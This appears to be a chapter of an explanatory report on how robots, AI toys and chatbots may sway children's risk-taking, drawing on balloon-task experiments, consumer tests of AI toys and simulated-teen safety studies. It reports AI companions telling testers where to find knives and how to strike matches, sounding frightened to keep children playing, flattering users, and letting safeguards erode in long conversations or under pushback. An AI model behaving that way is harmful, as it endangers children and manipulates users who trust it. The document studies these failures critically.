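When a child wants information, then, her beliefs about what the machine can see and know matter more than whether she thinks it can feel. *The Minds That Matter* supports this for plain facts. When two robots disagreed about the name of a strange object, children from about seven and a half tended to believe the one described as able to think over the one described as able to feel. They showed no preference when choosing whose generosity to copy. Since being described as able to feel did not make a robot more believable about names, it may not make one more believable about walls.

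None of these experiments separately tested whether a toy's tone alone can make a child excited or nervous. If it can, telling the child that the toy has no feelings might do nothing to prevent it.

The statement "I'm just an AI, so I don't have feelings" could also correct the wrong mistake. The girl on the wall is seven, old enough that she may already doubt that her toy feels excited. She may still assume that it knows how high the wall is, and the statement would not change that assumption.

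## Can a machine make people take more or fewer risks?

Researchers can't put a child in danger to see whether a talking toy persuades her to take a risk, so several teams have used a computer game in which players can lose money but can't get hurt. The players were all at least 16, so these experiments are better evidence of whether a machine can change risk-taking at all than of how strongly it would affect a seven-year-old.

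### How the balloon task works

The game is called the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or balloon task. The player pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds a penny to a temporary bank. The player can stop at any point and keep the money. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses everything earned on that balloon and moves on to the next. A game usually has 30 balloons.

In the standard version, a computer picks each balloon's bursting point at random between 1 and 128 pumps, with every number equally likely. The first pump has a 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon. If the balloon survives, the second has a 1 in 127 chance, and so on. A player who plans to make n pumps has a (128 − n)/128 chance of collecting n pence, and so earns an average of n(128 − n)/128 pence per balloon.

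| Planned pumps | Chance of a burst | Average earnings per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 16.9p |
| 40 | 31% | 27.5p |
| 50 | 39% | 30.5p |
| 64 | 50% | 32.0p |
| 80 | 63% | 30.0p |
| 100 | 78% | 21.9p |

Average earnings peak at 64 pumps. A player who has made 63 has a 64 in 65 chance of gaining another penny and a 1 in 65 chance of losing all 63, so one more pump is just worth making. After that, each pump loses more on average than it gains.

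Players have to guess the odds of a burst because nobody tells them. They are unsure how dangerous the next pump is, much like a child who looks to an adult before jumping. The game records their risk-taking but not their risk judgment, because players never report how likely they think a burst is.

### A robot that urges players on

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 180 psychology students into three groups. One group played a balloon-pumping game alone. Another played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

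The median player whom the robot encouraged made 1.23 times as many pumps and burst 1.38 times as many balloons as the median player who played alone. Those who sat beside a silent robot played much like those with no robot. Other people can increase risk-taking just by being present, but this robot increased it only when it spoke.

The encouraged players also earned 20% more than those who played alone. The robot questioned a player's decision to stop only when the player had made fewer than 50 pumps, a stage at which another pump still earned money on average. If it had urged players on at 90 pumps, following its advice would have cost them money. The experiment is evidence that a robot can make people take more risks, but the extra risks in this case were mostly worth taking.

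Hanoch and colleagues also compared the number of pumps players made just before and just after a burst. Players who were alone typically cut back by about a fifth, while those the robot encouraged did not. The researchers suggest that the robot's encouragement outweighed the players' bad experience. But players with the silent robot did not reliably cut back either, so the encouragement may not have been the cause.

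### A robot that urges caution

In *Robots to the Rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) tested encouraging and discouraging messages on 172 students, who played for raffle tickets instead of pennies. Pepper encouraged 60 students and discouraged 61 with remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". The other 51 played without a robot. In both robot groups, Pepper spoke when a player tried to collect their winnings before pumping a balloon 50 times, and also commented on six randomly chosen balloons.

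Players who were discouraged from taking risks made about 37% fewer pumps than those who played alone (a coefficient of −0.47 on a logarithmic scale) and had about a third fewer bursts. Encouragement made no detectable difference. Its results were compatible with anything from a 14% decrease in pumps to an 8% increase, which is hard to reconcile with the large increase in the 2021 study. The earlier finding about bursts did not recur either, as none of the three groups reliably changed its play after a burst.

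Solo players rated themselves more willing to take risks than the other two groups did, which could have hidden an effect of encouragement. Gummerum and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in the random assignment. However, the students answered the question after the game, and solo players had also given the highest ratings in 2021, so playing with a robot may have changed how the others saw themselves.

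The effect of discouragement is better supported. It remained after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk. The study had no silent robot for comparison, but the discouraged group also made far fewer pumps than the encouraged group. Both groups had the same robot in the room, so the difference must have come from what it said.

The students whom the robot discouraged were cautious and earned about 36% fewer points, because it warned them against risks that were worth taking. It told them they were risking too much even when they had stopped before 50 pumps. They could not tell that the warning was unjustified, and many evidently acted on it.

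Players with a better impression of the discouraging robot made fewer pumps, but there was no clear pattern of this kind for the encouraging robot. The impression score combined how likeable, intelligent, humanlike and lifelike the robot seemed, so likeability alone may not explain the result. Players also rated the robot after the game, so following its advice may have led them to like it more. If liking a robot does strengthen its warnings, a child might listen when a favourite toy told her to get down from a wall, whether or not the wall was dangerous.

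### The same game with teenagers

The youngest players in these balloon studies were 113 Italian pupils aged 16 to 18. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), each pupil played 30 balloons alone and then 30 with an on-screen character. The character spoke every three to seven seconds, telling some pupils to be careful and slow down, and others not to be afraid and not to stop.

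| Character's message | Average total pumps alone | Average total pumps with the character |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 1,158 | 1,042 |
| Encouraging | 1,204 | 1,202 |

Discouraged pupils also earned about a quarter fewer points than they had alone. All the characters had the same voice. Some looked human and others looked like robots, but their appearance made no clear difference.

Because everyone played alone first, practice could have affected the second game. Di Dio and colleagues think pupils may have taken extra risks in the first game to find out how far they could go. If so, they would have pumped less in the second game anyway, and encouragement may have prevented the drop. A group that played alone twice would have shown whether this happened. Comparing encouraged and discouraged pupils in the second game avoids this problem. Encouraged pupils made about 140 more pumps, after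 the researchers adjusted for first-game results and other differences, but this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement.

### Touch and personal advice

A child can hug a talking toy, and touch may make encouragement more effective. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024), 38 adults played four versions of the balloon task in varying order. In three versions, a Nao robot encouraged them to keep pumping. In one of these, they also shook its hand, gave it a high five or touched its head, and in another they held it on their laps.

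| Condition | Average pumps on balloons that did not burst |
|---|---|
| Encouragement and brief touch | 62 |
| Encouragement with the robot on the player's lap | 61 |
| Encouragement without touch | 56 |
| No robot | 55 |

Both kinds of touch raised the score, while encouragement without touch made no reliable difference. Profits did not differ clearly between the four conditions. Players seemed least stressed in the brief-touch condition, based on heart measurements, so they may have felt more comfortable taking risks.

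Ren and Belpaeme then had 36 other adults touch a plastic box with a similar texture in response to messages on a screen. This had no effect, and the researchers concluded that touching a robot influences people because it is social. But the box also had no voice or gestures, so it differed from the robot in several ways. No one touched a silent robot, so it is unclear whether touch would increase risk-taking without encouragement. *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022) appears to describe the same robot experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

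People can also become attached to a machine by customising it. In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (2024), Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues let 62 adults name a Nao robot, change its voice and decorate it. Half then played the balloon task with that robot, and half with a plain replacement. In this version, balloons burst after 16 pumps on average, and players had to ask for the robot's advice before they could collect their points. The robot nodded and said it would inflate the balloon, or shook its head and said it would not.

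The researchers had told players that the robot was learning their style of play, but it chose its advice at random. Players still pumped more after the robot advised them to inflate than after it advised them not to. Those with a customised robot felt more ownership of it but didn't follow its advice any more closely. They had spent only a few minutes decorating it, so this is weak evidence about long attachments, such as a child's attachment to a toy they have slept beside for a year.

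### Do warnings work better than encouragement?

| Study | Effect of encouragement | Effect of discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoch and colleagues | Median pumps 23% higher | Not tested |
| Gummerum and colleagues | No detectable effect | Pumps about 37% lower |
| Di Dio and colleagues | No detectable effect | Pumps about 10% lower |
| Ren and Belpaeme | No detectable effect from speech alone; higher scores with touch | Not tested |

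The table omits the study by Ahmed and colleagues because its players heard advice on every balloon in the robot's game, so the study cannot show which of the two messages changed their play.

Discouragement reduced risk-taking in both studies that tested it separately. Spoken encouragement without touch increased it in only one of four studies. These few studies come from overlapping research teams, but they suggest that a machine can more easily make people cautious than bold. Similarly, negative emotional signals seem to influence babies more than positive ones.

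One possible reason is that stopping is always safe in the balloon task. A player who follows an unnecessary warning gives up a few pence, while one who follows bad encouragement can lose everything on that balloon. Not knowing the odds may matter too. Di Dio and colleagues describe an experiment in which other people's cautious choices made adolescents more cautious when they had no information about the risk, and other people's risky choices made them bolder when the risk was minimal.

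If children respond in the same way, a toy that sounds alarmed when there is no danger might change their behaviour more often than one that sounds cheerful when there is. The misplaced cheer could still do more harm, because a child who jumps off a wall that is too high may break an ankle, which is worse than missing out on a safe jump.

### Do children go along with robots when adults don't?

The best evidence that children and adults respond differently to robots comes from a test of conformity. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked 60 adults and 43 children aged seven to nine which of three lines was as long as a target line. The correct answer was easy to see. Some participants answered alone. Others answered after three small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. A third group of adults answered after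 three people who did the same.

Adults made more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, and 83% of the mistakes in that group matched the people's answers. Wrong answers from the robots had no such effect on adults. But children made more mistakes when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their wrong answers in those rounds matched the robots'. A child choosing at random between the two wrong lines would have matched them about half the time. The children were no less accurate when the robots were right, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

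The study by Vollmer and colleagues is the most direct evidence that children may go along with a machine in a situation where adults would not. But the children were judging lines, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. They also faced three robots that agreed with one another, whereas a child usually has one talking toy. In the human experiments that inspired this one, conformity fell sharply when one member of the group disagreed. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought the robots into their school. The study did not test children with three other children, so it cannot show whether robots influence them as much as friends do.

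Children do not copy everything a robot does. *Who will you imitate?* describes a school game in which children could imitate a Nao robot's ordinary and odd movements. Most said afterwards that they had copied the robot, but videos showed they had copied the odd movements less than they claimed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right. When asked, children may therefore also overstate how often they would follow a toy's advice.

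Adults may resist robots only when they can see the answer for themselves. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2023) had 75 adults estimate lengths without telling them whether they were right. Each then saw an estimate supposedly from a person, a robot or a computer, and could move their own towards it. The same program generated all the partners' estimates, but people moved theirs furthest when they thought their partner was a robot. The difference shrank as they saw more of their partner's answers.

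This helps explain why adults ignored robots that were wrong about obvious lines but sometimes followed a robot's advice about balloons. It also matches the slope experiments, in which toddlers took their mothers' advice mainly on slopes they could not judge for themselves.

There is less evidence on adolescents than on children or adults. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), a talking robot head defended a wrong answer to a geometry problem to 22 secondary-school pupils, who had all already worked out evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's answer immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. Neither this experiment nor the team's earlier one with electric circuits compared the robot with a human tutor. Still, half of the pupils changed their minds only after the robot argued with them, and an AI companion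 can also keep a conversation going after a child first says no.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees with you?

The balloon robots followed a script whatever the player wanted to do, but chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with or praise users regardless of the facts. If a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to jump, it may just strengthen that inclination.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this worry on 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them for real money. Some involved risk, such as dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more supportive.

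The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first inclination. Yet it moved people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it still gave them enough information and counterarguments to make some of them reconsider. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push participants further apart.

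In the more supportive version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's position. The benefit disappeared, and people ended up about as far apart as those who had not used a chatbot. The researchers found no sign that risky decisions followed a different pattern from the rest.

These results make it less likely that ordinary sycophancy drives adults to extremes, but they don't show that chatbots make people safer. If a chatbot moves both groups towards the middle, it will make risk-takers more cautious and cautious people more willing to take risks. Either change could help or harm someone, depending on whether their original judgment was right.

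The reassuring result also depended on what the chatbot said. People's choices came closer together when it raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts, while its flattery mattered least. A toy that answers "Jumping is so much fun!" praises the idea and gives no reason to hesitate, so it is more like the extra-supportive chatbot than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who rarely used AI moved less towards the middle, perhaps because they had not learned to discount its agreement. Young children may not have learned this either, but no children took part.

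### What can these experiments tell us about a child on a wall?

The experiments show that a machine's words can change how much risk people take in a game, even when the machine has no more information about the danger than they do. It is less certain that the effect would be the same size in children. The line experiment and the museum study suggest that children may be easier to influence than adults. In the museum study, younger visitors moved furthest towards other people's risk ratings. However, the students in the 2025 balloon study had no experimenter in the room. Children who worked with a robot often looked at a nearby adult, so a parent's expression could outweigh whatever the robot said.

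Players in the balloon task also risk only pennies, not broken bones. People who pump more in the task tend to take more risks elsewhere, and smokers score differently from non-smokers. But this does not mean that a robot that makes someone pump more for ten minutes will also make her bolder on a wall. Players see the result of each choice within seconds and then try again with a new balloon, while someone who makes one bad jump may be too badly hurt to try again.

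The balloon studies' findings on spoken urging are hardest to extend to emotional signals, because none of the studies isolated the effect of an expressed emotion. "Why did you stop pumping?" implies that the player should continue, and "I think you are risking too much" states an opinion. Players could have complied because they thought the robot knew something, because they wanted to please it or because they were tired of its comments. A gasp as the balloon grew would convey alarm without telling anyone to stop. The closest example was the Italian characters' "don't be afraid", but that is also an instruction.

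Researchers could test this by having children pump up a balloon to win stickers while a robot watches silently, showing alarm, delight or, for comparison, neutral interest. Before each decision to pump or stop, the children could point to a picture showing how likely they thought the balloon was to burst. If the robot's delight led them to pump more while their estimates stayed the same, it would have changed their risk-taking but not their risk judgment.

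## How do today's companions respond when a child is near danger?

The robots in the balloon studies mostly followed researchers' scripts, but many companions on sale generate their own replies. Consumer groups, journalists and academics have begun testing what these products say about danger. Most of the testers were adults, or language models playing a young person, so the results don't show what a child would do after getting such a reply.

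A companion's reply can be wrong in its content or its emotional tone. Telling a child where to find the kitchen knives is dangerous in any tone. The tone is wrong when the companion sounds cheerful about a real danger or alarmed about something harmless.

One well-known case of dangerous content predates today's AI toys. In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested one it had found on the web, which was to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Her mother, who was in the room, shouted "No" and later said her daughter was too smart to have tried it. Amazon said it had updated Alexa to prevent it from recommending the activity again. Alexa was reading out a web page in its ordinary voice, so the fault lay in the content.

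In a BBC test in November 2026, a soft toy called My Baby Bunny made the opposite mistake, treating an ordinary question as an emergency. Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben”*, reports that the toy, recommended for children from the age of three, gave sensible answers about where babies come from. But when the tester asked what "sexual" meant, it replied, "I can't help with killing you", and urged the tester to contact emergency services or a trusted adult. It later apologised. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* suggests that the toy had misheard the question. Its advice would have suited a real emergency, but here it could have frightened a child. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports that the BBC could not identify the toy's maker, so it is unclear who would correct the mistake.

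### What toys told adult testers

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys in 2025 and asked them about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. One toy could not stay online long enough to test. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports how the other three answered.

| Toy | Maker's age range | What it told testers how to find | How it usually avoided a question |
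|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio | 3–12 | Plastic bags | Said it wasn't sure, or changed the subject |
| Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a face on a screen | 5–10 | Plastic bags, matches | Suggested asking a grown-up |
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | None given | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Suggested asking an adult, but often answered anyway |

The testers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. When they asked Kumma where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, then advised asking an adult for help.

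Kumma's most detailed answer was about lighting a match. It began with "safety first, little buddy" and said that matches were for grown-ups, but then explained in four steps how to strike one. It compared striking the match to strumming a tiny guitar, and blowing out the flame to blowing out a birthday candle. It ended by warning the child never to play with matches alone and offering to talk about fireflies. The reply gave a child usable instructions and made the activity sound like a party game. The warnings were clear, but nobody has tested whether a young child would remember them as well as the comparison to a birthday candle.

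Many children already know where their family keeps the knives, so the match instructions seem the more serious failure. They came from the language model Mistral Large, which the testers had chosen instead of Kumma's default, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A parent who changes this setting may not realise that the bear's safeguards could change too.

Murray and colleagues point out that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the table shows only a sample of what each might say. Whether a toy answers safely can also depend on how someone prompts it. A New York Times reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, though only with more aggressive prompting than a young child would probably use.

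OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025) classed the findings as a hazard because the news report it assessed described no actual harm. FoloToy suspended sales, and The National (2025) reports that the company changed its Kumma toy after an internal safety audit.

PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026, and Kumma did much better than before. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A company can evidently improve a toy's safeguards within a year, but Alilo's plastic bunny, made for children as young as three, still gave sexually explicit answers, as it had in 2025.

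The bunny also told testers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. After listing likely places for the bags, it added, "Let's try checking those spots", as if the search were a game they were playing together. GoLabs' AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. It sounded more like an instruction manual: "Lighting a match is simple, but it's important to do it safely".

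The test result most similar to the case of the girl on the wall comes from Britain, where 52 members of Parliament asked the government to stop sales of AI toys until companies had proved them safe. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. This is less worrying than if the toy had come up with the idea, but a girl's brother could make the same request, and she would then hear it in her toy's voice.

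Shops have reacted faster than most manufacturers. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. On 3 December, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was withdrawing many more and introducing strict safety checks for new ones.

### A frightened face when the child wants to leave

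In PIRG's 2025 tests, the clearest examples of misplaced emotion came when testers told the toys they had to go, not in conversations about knives or matches. When one tester asked Miko 3, "Can I go now?", the robot put on a scared expression, raised its hands to its face and turned its body from side to side. It then suggested another activity. Asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said it would be very sad. Grok once responded with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. On other occasions, both toys said goodbye without fuss.

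Murray and colleagues treated these reactions as a way of keeping children playing, but the reactions also matter for safety. Miko 3 displayed fear when there was no danger. A child who often sees that expression when she puts the robot down may pay less attention to it if it ever appears when there is real danger, much as babies used to a parent's negative emotion may pay less attention to it in other people.

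A toy's dismay could also discourage a child from doing the safe thing. If the girl on the wall said she was going to find her father, a toy that looked frightened or begged her to stay could keep her from her best source of advice.

### What happens in longer conversations

When PIRG's testers raised sex or drugs early in a conversation in 2025, all three toys tended to dodge the question or refer them to an adult. In longer conversations, lasting between ten minutes and an hour, Kumma began to discuss sex in graphic detail and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. In 2026, the filters on the panda and the Alilo bunny also became less reliable as conversations went on.

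OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. The developer's instructions make up much of that text at first, but after half an hour of play, most of it is the child's remarks and the toy's answers. A request that would have stood out at the start can then look like the natural next step in a game.

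Curio's toy Grok kept to a limit while staying in character. During a long conversation about Norse mythology, it talked happily about the glory of dying in battle. But when a tester asked whether they would have weapons as a Norse warrior, it refused and suggested a pretend adventure without them. Praising death in battle is hardly safer than imagining a sword, so the toy's limits didn't always match the danger, but they didn't weaken as the conversation went on.

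The Miko 3 robot usually retained nothing from one remark to the next. When a tester said his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not answer. This lack of memory kept it from drifting gradually into dangerous subjects. But if a child said "I'm standing on the garden wall" and then asked "Should I jump?", the robot might answer the second question as though the child were on the ground.

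The long conversations that PIRG describes in detail were mainly about sex. They give good reason to suspect that a toy's warnings about physical danger would also weaken over a long conversation, but the testers did not check this with an hour-long conversation that gradually moved towards a danger such as a balcony.

### Chatbots and simulated teenagers

Researchers have studied long conversations more systematically by simulating the young person. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, with a language model playing a teenager aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which had 106 scenarios about problems such as self-harm, abuse, medication and emotional reliance on a chatbot.

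At certain points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. Since the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see how the teenager's response affected the chatbot's safety. A second language model judged the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria.

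The chatbots' failure rate was 43.3% with no special instructions and 24.9% when a hidden prompt told them that the user was a teenager, that safety came first and that they should not encourage emotional dependence. The researchers counted a failure if a chatbot broke a criterion in any version of a scenario, so these rates are not the share of conversations that went badly. A chatbot tested on more versions also had more chances to fail.

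Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt helped every chatbot, but much more with some problems than with others.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or failing to address it | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
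| Failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, perhaps because a chatbot must recognise a danger before it can follow an instruction about it. A talking toy could have the same difficulty. An instruction to warn children about dangerous jumps won't help if the toy mistakes a question about jumping for part of a game.

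Chatbots also failed more often when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. Without the prompt, pushback raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and by 9.7 points on medication advice. The prompt reduced these increases to 4.0 and 7.7 points. Young children often ask again after a refusal, so this result may also be relevant to toys.

Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they wrote before replying. When this reasoning did not mention the risk as a concern, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but lacked a full plan for what the situation required, 58% failed. When it included both, 14% failed. When a chatbot chose to skip or delay a necessary step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. One wrote, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it". The saved reasoning may leave out part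 of what produced a reply, but it suggests that detecting danger is not enough if the chatbot then puts the user's wishes first.

The failure rates are approximate because a language model did the scoring. In a check of 30 conversations, it agreed with the majority of the clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. It agreed with them only moderately on how good the replies were. The researchers also could only imitate the protections that companies have for young users.

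### A simulated month

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30-day relationships. Six language models acted as companions to simulated users aged 3 to 29, who had different levels of psychological vulnerability. Each day, the companion received a safety score from 0 to 4.

The companions scored lower on average with simulated users aged 3 to 6 (2.91) than with those aged 7 to 13 (3.17). In the youngest group, one of their lowest scores (2.24) was for how they handled being treated as an authority. A toy that lets a child believe it is always right would be especially risky if it misjudged the danger of a wall.

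Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety, because many companions' average scores fell below their first-day scores. By day 30, between 37.5% and 55.6% of trials, depending on the model, had an average at least as high as their first-day score. This is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because if scores varied at random with no change in safety, about half of the trials would still end with an average below their first-day score.

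The "Physical Directive" category, for ages 3 to 6, comes closest to the girl's question. Only six of its 18 trials kept up their first-day score, but with so few trials, chance could explain the result. The simulation is also least convincing at this age. A language model can imitate a four-year-old's vocabulary, but it may not reproduce how a child that age mishears, changes the subject or leaves out the most important fact.

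### Why a companion may sound cheerful about danger

None of these tests measured how often companions sound cheerful about danger. PIRG tested whether toys would give out dangerous information, and readers can judge the toys' tone only from the replies it quotes. Mock and colleagues scored whether chatbots broke safety limits or failed to offer support. Shen and colleagues scored safety as a whole, so their scores don't distinguish a reckless instruction from a sensible one given in a silly voice. Still, the way companies build companions gives several reasons to expect misplaced cheerfulness.

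Some of the bias comes from training. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model to predict which replies people will like, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well on those predictions. People often like replies that agree with or praise them, so the language model can learn to be sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said a likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

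A rating records whether someone liked a reply, usually before they have seen its consequences. An enthusiastic answer about jumping may please a child and a refusal may annoy her, but the rating will not change if she then twists her ankle.

The manufacturer then gives the toy a personality. Kumma introduced itself to PIRG's testers as "your best AI friend", and Grok as "your cheeky rocket buddy". An instruction to be playful applies to every subject unless the manufacturer makes an exception for danger. Kumma's answer about matches looks like the result of two instructions, one to mention safety and one to be fun, with no rule for which takes priority.

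Safety filters are unlikely to correct the tone, because they mainly screen for forbidden subjects. "Jumping is so much fun!" mentions no knives, drugs or sex, and it would be a good answer to a child on a trampoline. A filter that checks only the words would let it through even when the child is near danger.

The toy also can't see the wall, and it may not hear the question correctly. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a violent computer game. When a tester said "Hey Miko, dance", it explained how players in the game dance to celebrate. If the girl's toy misheard her question as "Can I jump on the ball?", it might cheerfully answer that question instead of hers.

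Finally, the danger may emerge gradually. The girl might say that she is a pirate, then that her ship is very high, and then that she is going to jump into the sea. Each remark fits the game, and a good playmate would go along with it. The saved reasoning in SAFE-Teen shows that chatbots were more likely to treat a warning sign as a safety concern when the information was clearer. They did so in 69% of opening messages that contained a warning sign, in 79% of cases after a partial disclosure, and in 89% after a full one.

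Failure rates depended less on how much the simulated teenagers revealed than on whether they refused help or pushed back. A companion that knows the full situation may therefore still give in to a child who insists. Nobody has varied a toy's training, character and information separately, so it is unclear which contributes most to its cheerful tone. But the effect of the prompt in SAFE-Teen suggests that manufacturers could make a large difference by changing only the instructions they give the companion.

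### How children treated the toys

Children do not always enjoy a companion's friendliness. In the summer of 2025, University of Washington researchers invited eight children aged 6 to 11 to play with three Curio toys over two sessions. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that the children started by asking the toys their names and testing what they could do. They were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven, but disappointed that the toys did not react to having their toes tickled.

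The toys often handled more complicated questions badly. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. They seem unlikely to ask one of these toys whether a wall is safe to jump from, or to believe its answer.

A study of eight children in a university room cannot show how most children behave at home. The children were playing together, which makes insulting a toy more fun, so a child alone in the garden might be more patient with it. Aayushi Dangol, one of the researchers, warned that such toys may also give wrong answers, flatter children excessively or manipulate them into becoming attached.

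The BBC also had families try its two toys at home. Ancsy reports that the children heard nothing dangerous, but their parents were disappointed because one toy talked too much and the other was slow to answer. Dangerous replies may be uncommon in ordinary play, when nobody is trying to provoke them. But a few families could easily miss a rare fault, and a toy that sells in large numbers will have many more conversations than any test can cover.

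Both groups of children used toys that listened poorly or responded awkwardly. Manufacturers have good reason to fix these problems, so children may be less dismissive of later versions.

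## What would it mean for a companion's emotional signals to match the danger?

A talking toy could avoid every forbidden subject and still sound equally pleased about jumping off a kerb and jumping off a balcony, so a child couldn't judge the danger from its tone. An emotional signal is calibrated if its strength matches the actual danger to this child in this situation. To find out whether a companion's signals are calibrated, we need to know how often it sounds cheerful or alarmed both when there is danger and when there is none. If a father always looks frightened near a cliff but looks just as frightened near a puddle, a child can't tell from his fear which is dangerous.

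What the child concludes from the signal also matters. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in written answers, where a language model can sound certain about something false. The researchers call a model calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated predictions. For example, when doctors read a model's notes and put the chance of a diagnosis at 40%, that diagnosis should turn out to be right 40% of the time. The researchers trained a small model by rewarding text that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. It was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate.

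Band and colleagues worked with factual text, but their definition also applies to tone of voice. A toy's "Ooh!" is calibrated if the children who hear it form estimates of risk that match how often children in their position get hurt.

### How far should a signal change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance of injury means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule is:

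Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears when there is danger, divided by how often it appears when there is none. A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in both cases, so it shouldn't change the child's judgment of the risk. A signal with a ratio above 1 is a warning and one with a ratio below 1 is a reassurance, and either is stronger the further the ratio is from 1.

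Seven-year-olds don't do this arithmetic, but even much younger children treat other people's feelings as evidence. *"Yay! Yuck!" toddlers use others' emotional responses to reason about hidden objects* (Smith-Flores and Feigenson, 2022) describes an experiment in which a woman looked into a box, reacted, and took out one object without showing it. Two-year-olds then searched the box for longer if she had said "Yay! Yuck!" than if she had said "Yay! Wow!", apparently because they reasoned that one object was unlikely to have caused both "Yay!" and "Yuck!" Bayes' rule shows what a child should conclude from a signal, and so how far a misleading signal could take her from the truth.

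### A cheerful voice on the garden wall

Suppose the girl on the wall has a 30% chance of hurting herself if she jumps. Her father would look cheerful in 20% of the cases where she would get hurt and 90% of the cases where she would land safely. Her companion would sound cheerful in 90% and 95% of those cases, respectively. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Her father's cheerfulness has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22. It lowers the odds of injury from 0.43 to about 0.10, which is a 9% chance. The companion's cheerfulness has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or 0.95, so it lowers the chance of injury only from 30% to 29%. The difference is easier to see over 1,000 such jumps, of which 300 would hurt her.

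| Who is cheerful | Before a harmful jump | Before a safe jump | Chance of injury, given a cheerful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 60 of 300 | 630 of 700 | 60 in 690, or 9% |
| Companion | 270 of 300 | 665 of 700 | 270 in 935, or 29% |

If the girl interprets the companion's cheerful voice as she would her father's, she will think her chance of injury is 9% when it is really 29%.

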